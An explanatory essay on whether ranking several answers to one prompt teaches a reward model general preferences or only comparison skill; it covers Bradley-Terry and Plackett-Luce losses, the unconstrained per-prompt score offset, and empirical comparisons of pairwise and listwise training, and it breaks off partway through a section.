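# Does Ranking Many Answers to One Question Teach Values or Only Comparison Skill?

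## What is learned from ranking answers, and what would count as learning values?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, such as helpfulness or safety. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a core intuition for why the method works. So developers show people several answers to the same question and ask which are better.

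Judges nearly always compare answers to the same question. A person might compare two replies about headache tablets, or two about a tax form, but not a reply about tablets with one about tax. Developers then use the results to grade answers to questions that no judge saw. Whether that is sound depends on whether such comparisons can teach a preference that holds in other situations, or only skill at telling better from worse among answers to a familiar kind of question.

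### From a ranking to a trained model

A prompt is the question or instruction that a user gives a language model. Take this invented one: "I took 1,000 mg of paracetamol an hour ago and still have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen now?" A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. Developers sample some number of them, K. Here K is four:

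- Answer A: yes for most healthy adults, with a list of people who should avoid ibuprofen (anyone with a stomach ulcer, anyone late in pregnancy) and the symptoms that call for a doctor.
- Answer B: yes, and a dose. No warnings.
- Answer C: a refusal to discuss medicines, and advice to see a doctor.
- Answer D: advice to take another 1,000 mg of paracetamol right away, which is too soon and could be dangerous.

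A labeler, hired to judge answers, ranks four answers to the same prompt A, B, C, D from best to worst, though another labeler might well put C above B. The first labeler's ranking contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as its score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. For each pair, training minimizes the quantity

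−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeler preferred, y_l the one the labeler ranked lower, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The σ term is the estimated chance that a labeler prefers y_w, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A currently scores 2.1 and B scores 1.2. The gap is 0.9, σ(0.9) is about 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. Since the labeler did put A first, training widens the gap a little.

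Developers can use the finished reward model to select answers, by sampling many for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. They can also use it to train the language model. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In both cases, no person looks at the new answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early and much-copied example. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. What the language model learned in that last stage depended on how well the reward model scored answers nobody had ranked.

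### Many answers per prompt, or two

InstructGPT is also the standard example of dense ranking. Its labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did this to collect comparisons faster, since a labeler who has read the prompt and all its answers can rank them without starting again for every pair. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, which caused problems in training until the team grouped them by prompt. Labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money.

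A year later, Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings for *Llama 2* (2023), mainly because pairs allowed a greater variety of prompts. Ranking nine answers to one prompt gives 36 pairs, while 36 pairs collected separately could cover 36 prompts. Each labeler wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and graded the choice from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these grades to require a wider score gap for stronger preferences. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

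Neither team compared its design with the other's, so these engineering choices don't show which design teaches more. But there is a hint in Meta's decision to collect new comparisons every week on answers from its newest models. The team did this because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those in its training data.

By 2025, AI judges had taken over much of the dense comparing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes this in unusual detail. NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on people's judgments of answer pairs and some synthetic safety data. This reward model is a language model that reads two answers side by side, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each answer a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. During RLHF, the model being trained writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the judge,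 so the team arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbors, which takes 16 calls. An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from those two comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar judge but compares every pair.

RLHF is also a smaller part of training than it once was. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it comes after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results and on software engineering, and is used to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The largest companies still use human judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and describes the goal of this later training as behavior in line with a written constitution. OpenAI lists material from human trainers and researchers among the training data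 for GPT-5.6. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the field, and knows of no open model as of 2026 whose makers released all their human preference data along with the methods behind it.

### Reasons or cues

Ranking many answers plausibly teaches more about why people prefer one answer to another. Every comparison among A, B, C and D holds the question fixed. A and B differ mainly in the warnings. A and C differ mainly in whether the person gets any help, and the labeler's choice of C over D shows that a useless answer can still beat a dangerous one. If the labeler had seen only A and D, A might have won for its warnings, its safety or just its length, and the ranking would not show which. Extra answers help distinguish these explanations, so a reward model trained on them has a better chance of applying the right reason to another question.

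*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) provides some early evidence that, for the same amount of annotation, adding answers helps more than adding prompts. In one of its settings, a small model trained on four answers to each of 12,000 prompts scored 59.24 for harmlessness, while one trained on two answers to each of 24,000 prompts scored 57.01. However, another reward model did the scoring, on the same collection of dialogues that supplied the training data. The extra answers could have raised the score by exposing reasons for preferring one answer to another, or by exposing cues that happen to work on that collection.

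A reward model may instead learn to rank answers by superficial cues. Answers sampled from one model tend to resemble each other, and the reward model can order them using any feature that correlates with the labeler's choices. Suppose A is the longest of the four answers and D the shortest. Ranking by length then places the best and worst answers correctly, and it may keep doing so on thousands of similar medical prompts, even though length is unrelated to what makes medical advice good. On a prompt that calls for a one-word answer, ranking by length gives the wrong order. Ranking more answers per prompt would give the reward model more practice at using such features.

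Comparisons between similar answers may also carry less information than they seem to. On pairs where labelers marked one answer as significantly better, *Llama 2* reports 80.7% accuracy for its helpfulness reward model on helpfulness comparisons and 94.3% for its safety reward model on safety comparisons. On the closest pairs, both figures fall to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. A ranking of nine answers probably contains many close pairs. Meta's team attributes the drop to subjectivity and to the small details that separate similar answers, and people also agree less on close pairs, so the drop doesn't show that the reward models had picked up bad cues. But if the labels on close pairs are mostly noise, a model can learn less from a long ranking than the number of pairs suggests.

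A judge's accuracy on comparisons is an incomplete guide to its usefulness in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites research in which generative reward models generalize better than the older kind that outputs only a score, whereas Lambert reports that they tend to trail the older kind on reward-model benchmarks. These findings could both be true if higher benchmark accuracy does not always make a judge more useful in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate judge on a fixed set of comparisons was not the best one to train against. Training the judge did help at first. With a trained judge that reasoned before deciding, the language model's rating on the study's Elo scale (a scale for win-loss results, as in chess) climbed to 803. It then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an off-the-shelf judge at the same step. With judges that answered directly,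 the trained one stayed ahead throughout. The late fall would be expected if a judge becomes less reliable as the answers move away from those it learned on, though other explanations are possible.

### Four tests

"Values" is too loose a word to measure, so this section uses the narrower idea of a general preference. A general preference depends on the prompt, holds on new kinds of prompt, and does not depend on which other answers were shown. Comparison skill is accuracy at ranking answers to the same prompt, when that prompt resembles those in training. A reward model can have a lot of this skill without much general preference, and the usual accuracy figures would not show this because they come from more comparisons of the same kind. Four other tests check for more than comparison skill.

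1. Does the score respond to the prompt? Keep answer B word for word, and change the question so that the user is eight months pregnant. The score ought to drop sharply. If the reward model has mainly picked up on tidy medical prose, the score will hardly move. A related result comes from the grading of long research reports with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences at close to chance. Rubrics generated for each prompt did substantially better, reaching about 65% with the best training methods.

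2. Do scores compare across prompts? Say answer A scores 2.1 and an answer about restarting a router scores 2.6. It's tempting to conclude that the router answer is better. But no labeler made that cross-prompt comparison, and the training formula uses only gaps between answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard the worst tenth of a large mixed collection needs these scores to be comparable.

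3. Do preferences hold on new kinds of prompt? A reward model trained on questions about medicines might face a dispute with a landlord. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6%, which is a good sign about new people and leaves new prompts open. The team also saw InstructGPT answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. That is encouraging. Still, it was an informal probe of the finished language model, which owes much of its ability to earlier training on ordinary text.

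4. Do preferences survive a change of choice set, the options a person sees together when judging? Take away answer D, or add a fifth answer that is a slightly worse copy of A. Neither change should affect whether A beats B. Many statistical models of choice assume something stricter, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): adding a third option leaves the relative odds of choosing the first two as they were. Lambert lists the number and presentation of options among the things that can alter measured preferences. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot react to the neighboring answers, but the human labels behind it may already contain their influence. With the ring of 16 answers in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, an answer's score can also depend directly on which neighbors it happened to get.

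A reward model that passed all four tests would have general preferences in the sense defined here. Passing would not show that the reward model, or a language model trained on its scores, cares about anything. The tests measure how scores respond to changes in prompts and options, and a system could pass them whether or not it cares about the person with the headache. The tests also would not settle whose preferences these are. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values". The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who followed instructions the researchers wrote. A reward model could apply that group's preferences accurately to every new kind of prompt and still be wrong for other people.

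## What does a ranking of answers to one question fix, and what does it leave open?

We can use algebra to settle part of one of these tests, whether scores are comparable across prompts, before training a reward model. Training uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so rankings can show how much better one answer is than another, but not whether any of them is good.

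### From pairs to full rankings

The training loss for pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With r again standing for the score, it sets the chance that a labeler prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

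Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions about labelers that this formula requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every answer has one definite value, and that each labeler sees that value with some personal error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstone model. In both models the probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so the problem described below arises in both.

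The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a full ranking of K answers by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all K answers and sets it aside, then picks the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers still available. If r₁ is the score of the answer in first place, r₂ the score of the answer in second place, and so on, then

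P(ranking) = exp(r₁)/[exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)] × exp(r₂)/[exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K)] × … × exp(r_K)/exp(r_K)

The final factor is always 1, since only one answer is left to pick. With K = 2, the product is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Three answers with scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance of picking the top-scoring answer first is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. That leaves 2.72 and 1, so the chance of picking the middle answer next is 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The whole ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The other five orders share the rest. Swapping the top two answers, for example, gives 0.216, and reversing the whole order gives 0.024. This calculation assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which real labelers may violate.

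### The missing constant

Now add the same number, c(x), to the score of every answer to prompt x. This number is a prompt offset. It may differ from prompt to prompt, but all answers to one prompt get the same amount. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that an offset leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. Since exp(r + c) equals exp(c) × exp(r), each factor in the Plackett-Luce product becomes

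exp(c) × exp(r_k) / ( exp(c) × [exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K)] )

and exp(c) cancels. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same 0.486 as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

Ranking more answers doesn't help. Dividing the top and bottom of a factor by exp(r_k) turns it into

1 / [ 1 + exp(r_{k+1} − r_k) + … + exp(r_K − r_k) ]

which contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. A longer ranking just multiplies more factors of this kind. A labeler who ranks nine answers instead of two gives information about eight independent gaps instead of one, and the offset stays as free as it was.

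N prompts with K answers each have N × K scores. Rankings constrain only the N × (K − 1) independent gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt, which leaves N offsets, one per prompt, whatever K is. One of these is harmless, because adding the same number to every score in the dataset changes no comparison. The other N − 1 affect comparisons between answers to different prompts. For the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, the rankings leave about 33,000 such offsets unconstrained.

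More elaborate training on rankings doesn't fix the offset either. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that with three or more answers, the Plackett-Luce loss is more informative than any single pair from the same list, but the extra information is about differences between scores. Their method guards against mistaken rankings by mixing in the loss for the worst-case order, which puts the lowest-scoring answers first. Adding the same offset to every score changes neither that order nor its probability.

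Asking labelers how strong their preferences are doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores either. The grades that Meta collected for *Llama 2*, from "significantly better" downward, describe only the size of the gap between two answers. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train reward models on indirect signs of strength, such as how far labelers agree or how quickly they decide. They state that their method, like Bradley-Terry, can recover scores only up to a constant shift.

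### Six answers in one pool

Suppose people could grade any answer on a single scale, whatever the prompt. Prompt A's three answers deserve 3, 2 and 1. Prompt B's deserve 0, −1 and −2, perhaps because it is a hard question that the language model got wrong every time. A reward model trained on rankings learns these scores instead:

| Answer | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, best | 3 | 0 |
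| Prompt A, middle | 2 | −1 |
| Prompt A, worst | 1 | −2 |
| Prompt B, best | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt B, middle | −1 | 2 |
| Prompt B, worst | −2 | 1 |

The learned scores have the right gap between any two answers to the same prompt, so they also put every such pair in the right order. The correct ranking for each prompt has probability 0.486 under both the true and the learned scores, so the training loss is the same for both.

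A developer then keeps the three highest-scoring answers of the six. Using the true scores would keep all three answers to prompt A, which average 2. Using the learned scores keeps all three answers to prompt B, whose true average is −1. This is the worst possible choice of three, even though the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

The term "true score" assumes that answers to different prompts can be compared. If people only ever compare answers to the same question, their judgments can't support the claim that prompt A's answers are better than prompt B's. The claim needs some other basis, such as grades given to answers one at a time. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses the HelpSteer dataset, in which annotators rated the helpfulness of individual answers from 0 to 4. *Poolwise* also shows that a loss based on matching ratings penalizes offsets. If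 annotators had rated the six answers at their true scores, the learned scores would miss each rating by 3, and a squared-error loss would add 9 for every answer.

### Where the constant matters

The offset is harmless for many purposes. A developer who samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same answer with or without it. Comparing two language models on the same prompts with the same reward model is also safe, because each prompt's offset shifts both models' averages equally.

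Reinforcement learning is a less obvious case. The usual objective is to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of writing answer y, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset c multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels.

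Suppose the reference model writes each of three answers a third of the time, and β is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then lead to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100. At the optimum, the reward model that chose the worst half of the pool would therefore produce the same language model as the true scores.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches the optimum, and large offsets can make the learning signal noisier. One remedy is to sample several answers to each prompt and subtract their average score from each answer's score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then become 1, 0 and −1, as do scores of 102, 101 and 100.

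Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, depends on the same cancellation. It skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, using β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] as the score. The full score also includes the term β log Z(x), which would take a great deal of computation, but this term depends only on the prompt and so cancels in every comparison.

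DPO does in a sense choose an offset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one version of the scores that differ only by offsets can take DPO's form. But that choice doesn't reflect quality, because DPO's scores measure how much more or less likely each answer has become than it was under the reference model. If the reference model writes each of the three answers to prompt A a third of the time, and does the same for prompt B, perfectly trained DPO scores would be 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 for both prompts, even though every answer to prompt A is better than every answer to prompt B.

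Problems arise when a decision pools answers from different prompts, as in filtering a dataset, or applies one fixed cutoff to all of them. Suppose a developer accepts any answer that scores above 0.5. With the true scores, the developer would accept every answer to prompt A and none to prompt B. The learned scores reverse this result.

Deciding that no answer is good enough also requires a cutoff. Suppose all four replies to the question about paracetamol and ibuprofen had been dangerous. The labeler would still have ranked one of them first. A developer who sees only the ranking can't distinguish this case from one where all four replies were excellent. A chatbot needs information that the rankings don't contain if it is to hold back its best answer when even that answer is bad.

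The offset also makes it harder to test whether a score responds to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that if the same answer moves from prompt x to prompt x′, the change in its score includes c(x′) − c(x). In the pregnancy example, the offset alone could lower the score of the reply that gives a dose without warnings, or it could hide a real drop.

A safer check also scores a second answer, such as the refusal to discuss medicines, under both prompts. If the answer giving the dose scores 1 point above the refusal in the original case and 2 points below it in the pregnancy case, the 3-point change in the gap contains no offset.

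### Which items have met

Statisticians ran into this problem long before language models, when ranking players and teams that had not all met. The matches can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each competitor and a line between any two that have played each other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the dots fall into separate groups with no line between them, the order of two competitors from different groups cannot be settled, however many matches are played within each group.

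*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the point in terms of strengths, which are the exponentials of scores. Doubling every strength in one group leaves the likelihood of the results unchanged. When labelers rank only answers to the same prompt, each prompt is a separate group, and doubling the strengths of its answers adds a prompt offset of about 0.69 to their scores.

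Even where the lines connect everything, the scores may have no unique best fit. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that, given a convention for where zero lies, a unique best fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two sets, some item in each set has beaten some item in the other.

A single ranking fixes the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between their scores. The answer in first place never loses, so raising its score always improves the fit. For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give a ranking of four answers a probability of 0.31. Scores of 30, 20, 10 and 0 give it more than 0.999, and still wider gaps fit even better. To learn the size of the gaps, a reward model needs repeated judgments that sometimes disagree, or evidence from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

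In practice, a reward model relies heavily on similarities between answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the outputs of competing language models. The arena data they describe contain more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In typical reward-model data, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can work with fewer because it computes scores from features of the prompt and answer, so a judgment about one answer affects the scores of similar answers.

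In a neural network, shared features also connect prompts to some extent, so treating prompts as separate groups is too simple. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the classical results still indicate what the data can support. Suppose labelers compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code. However many comparisons they make, their judgments give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

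A single judgment between prompts would begin to change this. A labeler could be asked whether the worst answer to prompt A is better than the best answer to prompt B. The chance of a yes is 73% under the true scores of 1 and 0, but 0.7% under the learned scores of −2 and 3. If the labeler says yes, the loss on this comparison is 0.31 for the true scores and 5.01 for the learned ones, so training now favors the true scores.

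Sun and colleagues make a theoretical case for collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts, and see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. It's less obvious that people can make these judgments well. To decide whether a decent poem is better than a script that almost works, a labeler would need a common standard, such as how well each answer serves the person who asked.

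### The offset a network settles on

Although we have so far treated the offset as something a reward model could set separately for each prompt, real reward models score every prompt with the same weights. A trained network therefore has some offset for every prompt, including those it has never seen.

A toy reward model might compute an answer's score by adding up weighted features, one of which records whether the prompt is about code. That feature has the same value for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in every comparison between them, and the rankings give no evidence about its weight.

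Another feature, the answer's word count, does vary between answers to the same prompt. If labelers tend to prefer longer answers, training might give it a weight of 0.01 per word. If answers about code run 200 words longer than poems on average, length alone will then add 2 points to their average score relative to poems. This offset is a side effect of a preference learned within prompts, since no labeler judged code to be better than poetry.

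With few enough features, there may be only one set of offsets that fits the rankings. A large network can fit the same rankings with many different sets, and the loss does not determine which one it learns. That depends on factors such as the network's design, its earlier training on ordinary text and any penalty on large weights.

The average score a reward model gives to answers to a prompt is far from random, though. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, studied three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They took 4,000 prompts from general chat, instruction following, math and coding, and had each of five language models write 32 answers to every prompt. They then used a linear model to predict the average score for a prompt from the prompt alone. For one of the reward models, the predictions explained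 between 46% and 59% of the variation across held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the answers. Within a single category, they explained less, from 19% to 50%. Such predictions would have been impossible if the scores had contained large offsets unrelated to the content of the prompts.

But a predictable average can still be wrong. The average combines the offset with how well the language model handled the prompt. A reward model that always gave code answers two extra points for length would also be easy to predict. Checking the offsets requires labels from outside the rankings, such as the individual ratings in *Poolwise*.

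Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations for the regularity, which they call speculation. First, reward models start as pretrained language models and usually train on many prompts with only a few answers each, which may push them toward a single scale for all prompts. Second, some answers, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts something in common. If training on many prompts with few answers encourages a single scale, then spending the same labeling effort on long rankings of fewer prompts could make scores less comparable across prompts. This is even more speculative, but it would be a real drawback of dense ranking, and measuring accuracy on within-prompt comparisons would not reveal it.

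## Does a full ranking teach more than the pairs inside it?

Ranking more answers leaves the prompt offset free, but it could still teach a reward model more about the gaps between answers to the same prompt. How much more depends partly on what the developer does with the ranking. Take the labeler who ranked the four headache answers A, B, C, D. There are three main ways to train on that ranking:

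- Split it into its six pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
- Fit the whole order at once with a listwise loss, usually the Plackett-Luce model.
- Keep only the top choice. The reward model learns that A beat the other three, and the developer throws away the order of B, C and D.

### Thirty-six pairs from one judgment

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but some pairs follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Thirty-six separate yes-or-no judgments could carry up to 36 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Nine answers have only 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking can carry at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits.

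Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores the dependence between them. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the three pairs were independent, there would be a 13% chance of a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No ranking can contain a cycle, so the pairwise loss assigns 13% of its probability to impossible results, while the Plackett-Luce model assigns them none.

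*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses the fact that, under Plackett-Luce, pairs from one ranking are independent if they share no items. The developer also has to choose the pairs without looking at the order. A ranking of nine answers gives at most four such pairs.

### InstructGPT's overfitting problem

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, so it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. They point out that each answer appears in K−1 pairs, where K is the number of answers ranked. With nine answers, each one can therefore contribute to eight separate updates in one pass. Their reward model was already prone to overfitting when it saw the same data more than once.

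To fix this, they kept all of a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged the loss over them. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model then processed each answer only once, which saved a lot of computation, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons greatly improved. Lambert adds that the averaging stops prompts with more answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

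The answer in fifth place out of nine shows why grouping a ranking's pairs in one batch might help. It wins four comparisons and loses four. If all the scores start out equal, the four upward and four downward pushes on its score cancel. If the pairs are shuffled across batches, the same answer goes through eight updates at different times, and each is another chance for the network to memorize something about it.

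InstructGPT's reward model overfitted because it saw the same answers repeatedly, which leaves open whether it learned reasons or local cues. Learning a cue such as length could even have raised its accuracy on held-out prompts of the same kind, so the overfitting isn't evidence that dense rankings teach such cues. The remedy didn't remove such cues from the data either, since the model still trained on the same answers ranked in the same order.

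### What splitting costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare splitting with listwise fitting mathematically. They assume that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of known features and that labelers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the listwise estimate has less random error because it uses the correct probability of the whole ranking, while splitting multiplies the correct pair probabilities as if the pairs were independent.

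In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the listwise method had the smaller error with both four and nine answers per ranking, and its advantage was larger with nine.

The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good. One way to express a ranking's value is as the number of separate judgments, each on a random pair of the same answers, that would estimate the scores equally precisely in the long run:

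| | Ranking of 4 | Ranking of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Value with a listwise loss | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Value when split into all pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Value when keeping only the top choice | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The formulas are 2(K − H) for the listwise loss, 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) for all pairs, and 2(K−1)/K for the top choice, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

A ranking of nine answers gives about as much information as 12 separate pairwise judgments, far fewer than the 36 pairs it contains. Splitting the ranking into pairs keeps most of that information. To reach the same precision, a listwise loss needs about one-eighth fewer rankings with nine answers and about one-sixteenth fewer with four. Keeping only the top choice loses much more, because it never gives more information than two separate pairwise judgments, however long the list is.

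Real rankings may be worth less than this because people find long lists hard to rank. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to have people rank no more than seven options. The theory also assumes the features stay fixed, but training a real reward model usually changes them.

*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) likewise finds that simply splitting complete rankings into pairs performs about as well as a listwise method. But when rankings are incomplete, according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), extracting every available pair and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that remains even with infinite data.

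Choosing pairs after seeing the order can also cause bias. Suppose labelers rank answers with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the developer keeps only the best and worst answer from each ranking. The developer would keep the pair scored 2 and 0 only when the third answer lands between them, which tends to happen when the two look far apart. In the pairs kept, the answer scored 2 beats the answer scored 0 about 20 times as often as it loses, while the true ratio is about 7. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would estimate the gap as 3 instead of 2, however many rankings the developer collected. Using all three pairs from every ranking would give the correct gap.

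InstructGPT's labelers could mark answers as tied, and OpenAI dropped the tied pairs, so the rankings were not always complete in this sense. The reassuring results for complete rankings therefore don't strictly apply to this data, though nothing suggests the resulting bias was large.

### Listwise and pairwise training in practice

The theory predicts a modest advantage for listwise training. Four experiments compare it with pairwise training, mostly using rankings from AI models instead of people. Three train language models with DPO and its variants.

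The earliest study is *LiPO*, by Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024). They had a small language model write eight answers to each prompt, which called for either a summary of a Reddit post or a reply in a dialogue. A larger reward model compared the answers, and the small model then trained on the results. The test prompts came from the validation splits of the same datasets.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also used eight answers per prompt, for about 60,000 prompts. Despite the title's reference to human judgments, a reward model supplied the training labels. They tested on 1,968 held-out prompts from the same collection and on two outside benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80 prompts).

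Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, had five language models answer each prompt and a reward model rank the results. They kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighboring answers. Their main test measures how well a trained model's probabilities reproduce rankings built the same way, so it stays close to the training data.

The fourth experiment used simulated robots instead of text. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a robot arm by how close the arm was to completing a task. They trained reward models on these rankings, then used the models to teach the arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. They tested each arm on the same task it had trained on.

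All four studies include a comparison between the plain Plackett-Luce loss and a loss on pairs:

| Test | Pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, summaries, win rate | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, dialogue, win rate | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 0.5B model, same collection, win rate | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 0.5B model, AlpacaEval, win rate | 57.2% | 57.1% |
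| Zhao and colleagues, 8B model, AlpacaEval, win rate | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Haldar and colleagues, 0.5B model, rank correlation | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Katkuri and colleagues, drawer, lists of five, success rate | 89% | 81% |
| Katkuri and colleagues, door, lists of five, success rate | 47% | 54% |
| Katkuri and colleagues, button, lists of five, success rate | 7% | 26% |

(The win rates of Liu and colleagues are against reference texts, and those of Zhao and colleagues are against the model before preference training.)

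The first two studies found almost no difference. The robot results vary more, but each is an average of only five runs. Plackett-Luce had the higher success rate in three of nine comparisons, which covered three tasks and three list lengths, and the lower rate in six. Its largest advantage, on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, where splitting rankings into pairs did better in practice than Plackett-Luce, even though longer rankings help Plackett-Luce in theory.

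Haldar and colleagues are the exception. In their comparison, Plackett-Luce gave a higher rank correlation than pairwise DPO on all three models, by 0.005 to 0.014. But they trained both methods for the same number of steps, and a ranking of five becomes ten examples when split into pairs, so the pairwise run may have covered far fewer rankings. If so, the result suggests that listwise training is faster, but not that a model learns more from the same rankings.

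### Better losses and other prompts

Some listwise losses beat training on all pairs more clearly. Liu and colleagues' own method, LiPO-λ, gives more weight to a pair when the two answers' labels differ a lot and when the model being trained places them far apart in the list. It raised the win rate to 90.6% on summaries and 92.6% on dialogue. In a three-way comparison, human raters chose its summary 40% of the time, against 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce.

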